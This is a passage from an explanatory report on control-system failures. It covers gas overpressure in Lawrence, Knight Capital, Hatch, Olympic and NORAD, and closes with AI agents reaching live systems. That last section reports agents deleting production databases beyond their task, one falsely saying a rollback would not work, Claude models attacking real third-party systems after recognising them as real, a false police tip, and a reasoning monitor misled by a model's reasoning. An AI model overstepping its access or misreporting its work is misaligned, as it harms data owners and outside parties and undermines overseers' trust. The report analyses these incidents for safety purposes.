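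The field engineer had about a year's experience when he took on the project in 2015. He said in an affidavit that he had asked the measurement and regulation department about sensing lines and came away believing that engineering had nothing more to do. NiSource did not require anyone to write down such conversations, so investigators could not establish what the department had told him.

Other people knew that the lines had to move. The construction leader in Lawrence emailed the measurement and regulation department in October 2016 to say that his team would be "eventually moving the static lines to the new outlet piping" (static lines are sensing lines). The employee who received the email had left the company by the time of the accident. The construction leader signed the project's safety reviews before and after sending the email, without objecting that the plans left out the move.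 The review form had an optional signature line for the measurement and regulation department, but nobody from the department signed. Higher-ranking engineers approved the project without checking each step.

NiSource blamed part of the failure on the city's suspension of the work, during which nearly everyone on the project changed. The NTSB rejected this, arguing that the same work order would have overpressured the network in 2016. That is true if the crew had followed it exactly. NiSource's argument depends on someone remembering the sensing lines and stepping in, which is possible. But even then, the only protection against an explosion was one person's memory, and the company had no procedure for passing that knowledge on.

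The most damaging document was an operational notice that NiSource itself issued in 2015. The year before, a crew digging beside a regulator station in Frankfort, Kentucky, had narrowly missed a sensing line without knowing what it was. The notice warned that a broken line would make the regulator open further, which "may lead to a catastrophic event", and that blocking or isolating the line would have the same result. This was the mechanism of the 2018 accident, and the field engineer had received training on the notice. But its remedy applied only to digging. Crews had to consult the measurement and regulation department before excavating within 25 feet of a station, and the Salem Street crew was more than 2,000 feet away.

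The NTSB concluded that a formal risk assessment would have found the hazard. In one common method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers examine how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. Applied to a sensing line, this method quickly reveals the danger. NiSource had already written down the effects of a sensing-line failure in 2015, but it had not applied that knowledge to pipe replacement. The company also had no management-of-change procedure for such work, which would have required a review of how an alteration might affect the rest of the plant.

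In much of American engineering, a licensed professional engineer must supervise the work, stamp the drawings and be personally accountable for them. Massachusetts, like many other states, exempted utilities from this rule. The engineer who signed the South Union Street documents did not yet have enough experience to take the licensing exam. The NTSB argued that a comprehensive review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. The evidence that a seal alone would have done so is weaker, because two licensed engineers had signed off on the project as managers and neither noticed the gap. Requiring a seal would have made one of them take charge of the details, but the sensing lines would still have been missing from the map.

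### Penalties and new equipment

The NTSB cannot fine anyone or enforce the law, as Hall notes in *NTSB Investigation and Findings*, so punishment was a matter for the courts. Columbia Gas agreed in February 2020 to plead guilty to violating the federal Pipeline Safety Act. A judge imposed the agreed fine of about $53 million that June, along with three years of monitored probation, according to WBUR's *Columbia Gas Ordered To Pay $53M Fine For Merrimack Valley Explosions* (2020). It was the largest criminal fine in the Act's history.

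Prosecutors set the fine at twice Columbia Gas's profit from its pipe-replacement programme between 2015 and 2018. They alleged that the company had put finishing projects on time, and so maximising its earnings, ahead of addressing a known risk. Their main evidence that the company knew of the risk was the 2015 notice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbia Gas Agrees to Plead Guilty*. NiSource avoided prosecution by agreeing to try to sell the Massachusetts business, give up any profit from the sale and carry out the NTSB's recommendations. ENR's *Massachusetts Utility Pleads Guilty to 2018 Gas Explosion* reported a sale price of $1.1 billion. In March 2020, a state judge approved a separate $143 million settlement for thousands of people affected by the disaster, according to WBUR's *$143 Million Columbia Gas Settlement Gets Final Approval From Judge* (2020).

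In the Merrimack Valley, Columbia Gas replaced the damaged system with a high-pressure one. Each customer now has a regulator at the meter, so a fault at a station no longer reaches the appliances directly. Each also has an excess-flow valve, which restricts the gas if the pipe to the house breaks. NiSource kept low-pressure networks elsewhere. By May 2019 it had located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs, and it was installing automatic pressure-control equipment and remote monitoring on every low-pressure network.

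On 31 December 2018, less than two months after the NTSB had asked it to, Massachusetts ended its exemption for gas work that could endanger the public. The NTSB urged the 34 states that still had an exemption to end it for gas projects. NiSource began requiring an engineer's seal on complex projects across its subsidiaries, though not on routine ones. A temporary bypass is one of its criteria for a complex project, so the South Union Street plans would probably need a seal today.

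### The federal rule in 2026

Federal reform has taken much longer. In September 2019 the NTSB asked the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator, to require overpressure protection that no single operator error or equipment failure could defeat. In 2020 Congress ordered changes in an act named after Leonel Rondon. PHMSA proposed a rule in 2023 but had not issued a final one as of September 2026.

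PHMSA's proposal, *Pipeline Safety* (2023), addresses most of what went wrong in Lawrence. Gas distributors would have to keep complete records of the equipment that controls pressure and review changes to it. Qualified staff would have to check construction plans before work begins and be on site to monitor the pressure during any construction that could overpressure a network.

An advisory committee considered the proposal on 28 May 2026. Its members come from government, industry and the public, and PHMSA's *Gas Pipeline Advisory Committee (GPAC)* (2026) lists a NiSource senior vice-president among the industry members. ITS (2026), a company that trains pipeline workers, reported that all seven of the committee's votes passed unanimously, five with conditions. *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026) says most of the conditions concerned limiting the rule to what Congress had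 ordered.

Whether the rule would prevent a repeat depends on its details. New, replaced or relocated low-pressure stations would need remote monitoring and at least two methods of overpressure protection. Speicher reports that PHMSA is considering whether to let operators use the same method twice. Two backup regulators that sense the same main could fail together, as the pair at Winthrop Avenue did, so the final text would also have to require separate sensing points. For existing networks, PHMSA is considering a choice between remote monitoring and mechanical pressure devices. The Merrimack Valley already had remote monitoring in 2018, but the controller in Ohio could only telephone a technician.

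Erin Kurilla of the American Public Gas Association, which represents publicly owned gas utilities, expects the final rule in the second quarter of 2027. According to ITS, she also expects operators to get a year or two to comply with the more demanding parts, which could delay those requirements until about January 2028, more than nine years after the explosions.

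## Test, retired and office software that acted on live systems

A wrong connection in software can be much harder to notice than the wrongly connected pipe in the Merrimack Valley. Well-known failures have come from an old program left on a live server (at a stockbroker in 2012), an office computer linked to a control system (at a nuclear power station in 2008), edits to a database that operators were relying on (at a petrol pipeline in 1999) and a test run on a computer that fed real screens (at a missile warning centre in 1979).

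None of these cases involves AI, although an AI agent with access to a live system could take any of the same routes. Only the stockbroker had anything like an optimiser, a program that kept sending orders until it met a target. In the nuclear and missile cases, safety systems or people reacted to false data. In the pipeline case, the operators could no longer use their controls.

### Retired code at Knight Capital

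Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent the stock market millions of orders that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The live system in this case was a market, not a physical plant. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

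The software was an order router called SMARS. It took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges to fill them. SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The old code could still send orders but no longer had a working count to stop it, so a 1,000-share order would look as unfilled after ten thousand trades as it had at the start. The stuck level sensor on the solvent tank has the same effect.

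The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing ran the code. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a programme for small investors' orders that would start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The new code reused a yes-or-no marker on each order, called a flag, that had switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new function instead.

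Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS, so "yes" still started Power Peg on that server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

That morning, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its orders also moved prices, so other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

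Knight had a warning nearly an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Other customers' orders for early trading had triggered the emails when they ran into the same installation mistake. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

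The firm also had financial limits, but none of them could stop the router. One limited the price of child orders, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the day's first auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic control. The main risk monitor had to be watched by someone who already knew the limits, because it did not display them, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were full, but it did not send this information to SMARS. Knight was able to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies.

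Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders still had the flag set to "yes", which then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

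Undoing a recent update is a reasonable first response to a fault that appears just after it, but this failed at Knight because the fault was in the old code, not the update.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and its trading loss was nearly forty times that amount. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

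According to the SEC's order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. That is probably right, but it would have left the router, SMARS, just as exposed to the next mistake. The SEC also faults Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison would have revealed a flood of child orders whatever its cause, even a fault nobody had thought to put on a checklist.

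### A two-way link at the Hatch nuclear plant

Knight's accident depended on a program that should have been deleted, but the program behind the shutdown of the Hatch nuclear power plant near Baxley, Georgia, was new and did what its designers intended. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Washington Post, 2008) describes the incident, based on a report filed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US nuclear safety regulator.

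On 7 March 2008, an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology operations, installed an update on a computer in the business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update synchronised the data on the two. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. The plant's safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut down the reactor, Unit 2, for 48 hours.

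Synchronising software copies data between two systems to make them match, which can do damage if it copies in the wrong direction. If an office computer restarts with an empty table and the software treats that table as the current version, it will empty the plant's copy too. An engineer who thinks the office computer only displays plant data would have no reason to expect this.

At Hatch, the separation that NIST advises between office and plant networks had failed before anyone installed the update. According to The Washington Post, company technicians already knew that certain computers on the two networks had full two-way communication. The engineer did not know that the new software synchronised data between them, or that restarting one machine would force a reset on the other. As with the sensing lines in Lawrence, some people in the organisation knew about the connection, but the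 person doing the work did not know what it could do. Monitoring requires data to flow out of the control system, but it does not require an office computer to write anything back.

The safety systems worked as intended. They treated missing data as a sign of danger and shut the reactor down. If they had kept using the last good reading, Hatch would have avoided a needless shutdown, but a reactor with the same design could keep running through a real loss of water if its instruments failed at the same time. Designers accept some false shutdowns to avoid that.

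False shutdowns still have consequences beyond two days without electricity from the unit. Under HSE's measure for process plants, a "low demand" safety system is one called on no more than once a year, so a single office update could use up the year's allowance.

The protection at Hatch also depended on the kind of error. A missing water-level reading is easy to recognise as a problem. If the synchronising software had instead copied an old but normal-looking level onto the control system, the safety systems could have accepted the false reading with no sign that anything was wrong.

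### Database work on the Olympic pipeline

On 10 June 1999, a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and spilled about 237,000 gallons into a creek that ran through a park. The petrol caught fire about an hour and a half later and burned along roughly a mile and a half of the creek. Two ten-year-old boys died of their burns, and an 18-year-old man drowned after the fumes overcame him. The owner, Olympic Pipe Line Company, put the property damage at $45 million or more.

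The NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002) gives a five-part probable cause. One part is that Olympic did development work on its SCADA database while controllers were using the system to run the pipeline.

Olympic operated 400 miles of pipeline from a control centre in Renton, near Seattle. It had two identical SCADA computers, one running the pipeline and the other serving as a backup. Shortly before 3 p.m., an employee began adding records for pump vibration measurements to the database on the computer running the pipeline. He was a pipeline controller temporarily assigned as system administrator, and he had no formal training in the SCADA software. The system allowed users to add records while it was running, so he was not bypassing any restriction.

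The error log was clean until about 3:10, when it began to show errors in the part of the database he had changed. He checked the format of his records several times, found nothing wrong, decided that something else must be the cause and left the control centre.

Meanwhile, another controller was switching the pipeline's delivery from one terminal to another. This normally raises the pressure upstream, and controllers usually respond by starting a second pump at Woodinville, farther along the line. The controller sent that command, but at 3:18:58 the computer logged that the command had failed. Without remote control, the controller had to ask an electrician at another station to shut down a pump there by hand.

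At 3:24:53, the Bayview terminal shut down without a command, and the valve at its inlet then began to close. Between 3:27 and 3:28, the pressure just upstream of the valve jumped from 215 to 1,494 psi, and the pipe burst about 23 miles upstream. Bayview had opened six months earlier, but Olympic had not finished the screens for it, so a controller would have had to build a display to see the pressure trend there.

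The backup computer did not help, because the SCADA system automatically copied each new database record to it. The administrator brought the backup into service at about 3:28, but it never worked properly, and he decided to go back to the original machine. A supervisor then deleted the new records, and the system was stable by about 3:48. The administrator said the records by then contained a typing error that had not been there when he created them. A duplicate computer protects well against a broken circuit board but poorly against bad data that both machines receive, as with the paired regulators at Winthrop Avenue.

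The failure also affected the response to the rupture. Olympic's leak-detection software ran on a separate computer, but it needed data from the SCADA system, including at least 15 minutes of readings as a baseline. At about 4 p.m. the controller asked whether the pipeline could restart, and the supervisor said yes. Pumping resumed at 4:16. The leak software issued an alert at 4:29, and a minute and a half later the controller started another pump. At about the same time, an Olympic employee on his way home phoned to report a smell of petrol at the creek. The controller closed the valves on either side of the break by 4:34, just over an hour after the pipe burst. Olympic estimated that about a third of the spilled petrol escaped as the line restarted.

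The rest of the NTSB's probable cause had little to do with computers:

- A contractor, IMCO General Construction, damaged the pipe in 1994 while working on a water treatment plant, and Olympic did not inspect the work adequately.
- Olympic misjudged the results of later inspections from inside the pipe, so it never dug up the damaged section.
- It opened Bayview without testing all the terminal's safety devices under realistic conditions.
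- It did not find out why the inlet valve at Bayview kept closing unintentionally.

Without the damage, the pipe should have held. The pressure at the break, estimated with a model of the flow, was 1,433 psi. That was slightly below the maximum for normal operation on that section and well below the 1,820 psi it had withstood in a test in 1966. The computer fault mattered too. The NTSB found that the controller could probably have prevented the rise in pressure if the system had been responsive. It also said that proper testing of the database changes might have revealed the errors before they affected the pipeline.

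The exact course of the computer failure is less certain. All the operators shared one login with full administrator rights, and the system did not record what people typed at its remote terminals. The controller and his supervisor declined to speak to investigators because of a criminal investigation. The security log contained no sign of an attempted break-in, although Olympic had connected the control room's network to its office network without a full firewall.

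### A simulated attack on NORAD's screens

Olympic's administrator knew that he was working on a live system, but the people watching the live system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, did not know that they were seeing a test. On 9 November 1979, the displays in NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack on North America that came from a test scenario.

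In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that staff could not immediately identify the attack as false, and that the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Officers called an emergency conference, one level below the kind that would bring in the president. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Neither the president nor the defence secretary was on board. No bombers took off, and the US did not raise the alert level of its nuclear forces.

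The false attack did not last long because the command posts had other sources of information. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none. The launch-detection satellites were working normally and had detected no launches either.

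According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate's armed services committee, this comparison was so useful because the same fault or natural event is unlikely to mislead both kinds of sensor. The satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while the radars track the missile itself. For submarine-launched missiles, readings from both also went to each of the four main command posts without passing through NORAD's computers, but data from the other warning sensors went only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other posts.

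Accounts of the timing differ a little. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. A historical note, *November 9, 1979*, says the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to declare that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different moments.

Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's new computers, and its output "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular display. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

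Brown told Carter that the military had eliminated the chance of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. That was too confident, because someone could still break the rule and connect the computer, and nobody could explain how the data had reached the main system.

NORAD then built a separate test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The centre had equivalent computers, so programmers no longer had to test software on the live system.

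Test messages soon caused trouble again. NORAD constantly sent them to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. According to Hart and Goldwater, they had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. This reproduced the error, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages so that they had no field for the number of missiles.

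Knight Capital had made a similar mistake ten months before the Power Peg losses. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the data to generate automatic price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight had no way to check whether its systems were relying on stale data. Afterwards, it added a check of the test data to a list and changed the controls on that system, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow.

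### What stopped each failure

| Case | What was connected | Why nobody noticed in time | What stopped it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Retired order code on a live trading server | Nobody checked the installation or acted on the emails | Knight stopped sending orders; no automatic limit did | About 45 minutes |
| Hatch, 2008 | An office computer with a two-way link to control data | The engineer did not know that a restart would reset the control system | Safety systems shut down the reactor | The shutdown lasted 48 hours |
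| Olympic, 1999 | New database records on the computer running the pipeline | The administrator checked his records and found no error | A supervisor deleted the records; the controller later closed the valves | About 38 minutes of computer trouble; just over an hour from rupture to closed valves |
| NORAD, 1979 | A test scenario and the live warning display | The display gave no immediate sign that the attack was simulated | Officers compared it with satellites and radars | Six to eight minutes |

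NORAD's officers could spend several minutes comparing sources because no weapon would launch without a human decision. The same method would have been too slow at Knight. At 1,500 trades a second, a six-minute check would have allowed more than half a million trades, so only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small.

Knight and Olympic each tried a standard remedy, but the system they fell back on also had the fault. Knight went back to its earlier software, which included Power Peg. Olympic switched to its backup computer, which had copied the new records. Knight could have stopped the unwanted trades by disconnecting SMARS from the market, even without understanding the cause. Olympic had no equally simple option, since stopping the flow was itself dangerous. The pressure had jumped when a valve closed.

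## AI agents connected to production systems by mistake

Knight's order router caused large losses, but it could only send orders. A conventional program uses the connections its programmers wrote into it, so an engineer can list in advance what it might damage. That list is much harder to make for a language-model agent, because the agent chooses its own steps and often has general tools, such as a command line. If a file on the same computer contains a password for the live database, or the network has an open route to the internet, the agent may use the password or the route even though nobody mentioned it.

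An old mistake can therefore become dangerous without anyone making a new one. A password left on a disk may go unused for years, as the Power Peg code did on Knight's servers, until a program searches the files and tries the passwords it finds.

The confirmed cases all took place in databases and computer networks. In some, people had left live credentials or permissions within an agent's reach. In others, they had put an agent in a test environment they wrongly believed was isolated.

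### Live credentials within reach

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running a 12-day experiment in building software with an AI agent from the programming company Replit, according to NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change, but the agent deleted his live database anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable and wrote "should never be possible".

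Replit had not automatically separated the development database, where programmers try things out, from the production database, which holds the real records. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which could still make changes.

Lemkin found the loss himself and posted about it on 18 July. The agent first told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. It did work, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reported that he suspected the agent of either inventing the answer or not knowing the recovery options. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback covered database changes. A user who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on recoverable data.

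Masad announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollbacks and a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them. The separation addresses the mistaken connection to production, and the planning mode gives users a freeze that the software enforces.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. In an account quoted by The Daily WTF, PocketOS's founder wrote that the agent searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave full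 control over the company's data at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to delete the live database and its backups.

Railway confirmed the most important weakness, which was that people had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they made it through the dashboard, the route they normally used. A program that sent the same command directly deleted the data at once, "with no way to undo it", according to Railway's blog, quoted by Tom's Hardware. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the delay to commands from programs. It also delayed the deletion of backups and began making the limits on tokens clearer, according to a summary on daily.dev.

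The Daily WTF criticises both companies because Railway issued tokens with unlimited permissions and PocketOS stored one in its codebase. These were real faults, and either company could have prevented the deletion without any advance in AI. But an ordinary script for the staging environment would never have opened the file containing the token, whereas the agent opened it and gained access to the live system.

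In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished season of a reality show weeks before its release. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup but did not entirely rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The case remains unconfirmed without more details from either company.

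### Test environments that people believed were sealed

The Replit and PocketOS agents worked for the owners of the data they deleted. In 2026, however, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its models had broken into the systems of organisations unconnected to its tests. Anthropic first reported the break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July.

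The models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. In its instructions, Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

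In two of the exercises, the model had trouble reaching its practice target and found a real one instead. On 9 September, Anthropic published a second report that added a fourth incident and corrected parts of the first report. The table combines both reports.

| Claude model | What it did to real systems | What it did when there were signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
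| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | Repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

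Anthropic did not detect any of this when it happened. It began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment meant to contain them and attacked another company, whereas the Claude models used a connection that people had left open. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, found three incidents by 24 July, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

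The earliest of those three incidents dated from April and went undetected for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while preparing files for outside investigators. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases of similar severity.

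According to Irregular, the activity was hard to detect because models in these tests are supposed to carry out attacks, so their records are full of behaviour that an ordinary security monitor would flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's July figures show six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any one test.

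In that exercise, the model played a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known website that used it. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target. Most runs stayed within the simulation, but in a handful the model went to the real website.

Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's July report describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. The two companies may be counting differently. The discrepancy still matters because Irregular could fix one bad scenario by withdrawing it, but a mistake about internet access could affect every exercise set up the same way.

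### One contractor, several laboratories

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August and blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration". According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular traced the Meta incident to the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular told Semafor that it was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

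Plant engineers would call this a common-cause failure. The laboratories are competitors with separate staff and models, but they used the same contractor, and a mistake in its test environment affected all of them. Because the disclosures share a cause, they provide less evidence about AI testing in general than their number suggests. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after the first OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that two cases in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, wrote at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

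Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and said it would check fictional names before each run, because somebody can register a matching website at any time. The most detailed list of remedies is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It admits that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and now asks its outside testers to do the following:

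- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Ask the model to look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when the target is offline.
- State which systems are in and out of bounds.
- Run a live monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds.

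Anthropic also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the environment and becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the first still applies. When Anthropic checked its internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. So the underlying error was not limited to the contractor involved in the known harm.

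### Evidence that the models discounted

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, reasoning that the models had been misled and had behaved accordingly. By that account, the false statement in the instructions worked like the stuck level sensor on the solvent tank.

The comparison fails because the models, unlike the tank's controller, had plenty of other information. Anthropic revised its verdict in September after re-running the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the system as real when shown individual results from the incident without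 the earlier context.

Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. It also regrets making strong claims in July about what the models believed, based only on their written reasoning. The internal research model's decision to stop now looks less reassuring, because the model continued the attack in most of the re-runs. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

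The company built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

Irregular says the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real website's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken into it. That may be right about capabilities, but it is less convincing about behaviour, since Anthropic's models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. However, Anthropic warns that a few isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

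Outside investigators may settle some of this. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October that METR's researchers had received access to internal systems. The detailed account of the models' reasoning still comes from Anthropic, which built them, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

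### Practice tasks on live websites

An agent can also do unintended things with internet access that its owners meant it to have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately connected it to the internet.

Anthropic reported more cases in October, some involving US government websites. In one, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It found a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description. The Philadelphia Police Department said the tip was dated 18 July and had been marked as spam, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications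 to the State Department, which did not process them, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg.

Anthropic considers these cases less serious than the earlier ones. It has stopped some of the tests, moved others to offline copies of the websites, and restricted what its models can do with some internet tools. The police tip is nonetheless a clear example of the wrong-equipment error. The task was practice, but the form belonged to a working police department, and nothing in the task required the agent to treat it differently from a practice form.

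### Safeguards that people had switched off

A sceptic can read the test incidents as ordinary security failures that happened to involve AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes them to people who had connected the machines to the internet, told the models they were offline and instructed them to attack, rather than to a model deciding to break out. These people had also deliberately left off the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

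Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the controls in its programming product would have blocked two of them. It believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

However, one type of monitor, which reviewed a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Like the backup regulator at Winthrop Avenue, the monitor relied on the same faulty information as the system it was meant to check. A record of the network traffic would have been more independent evidence.

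The sceptical reading also fits the deletions less well, because Replit's and PocketOS's agents were ordinary commercial tools doing routine programming work, and nobody had removed their safeguards for a test. Filters that look for hacking would have helped little anyway, since deleting a database or changing a setpoint is a legitimate command when the right person gives it.

### From databases to valves

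No publicly known case involves an agent moving physical equipment through a connection of this kind. An agent would also face more obstacles in an industrial process than Railway placed in the way of a deletion. Even a valid command may not produce a lasting physical effect. *PLCBench* (2026) tested language-model agents with access to commercial PLCs. Agents that successfully wrote to a controller went on to achieve the intended physical result 44.2% of the time, and 64.0% of the time when they could observe more of the process.

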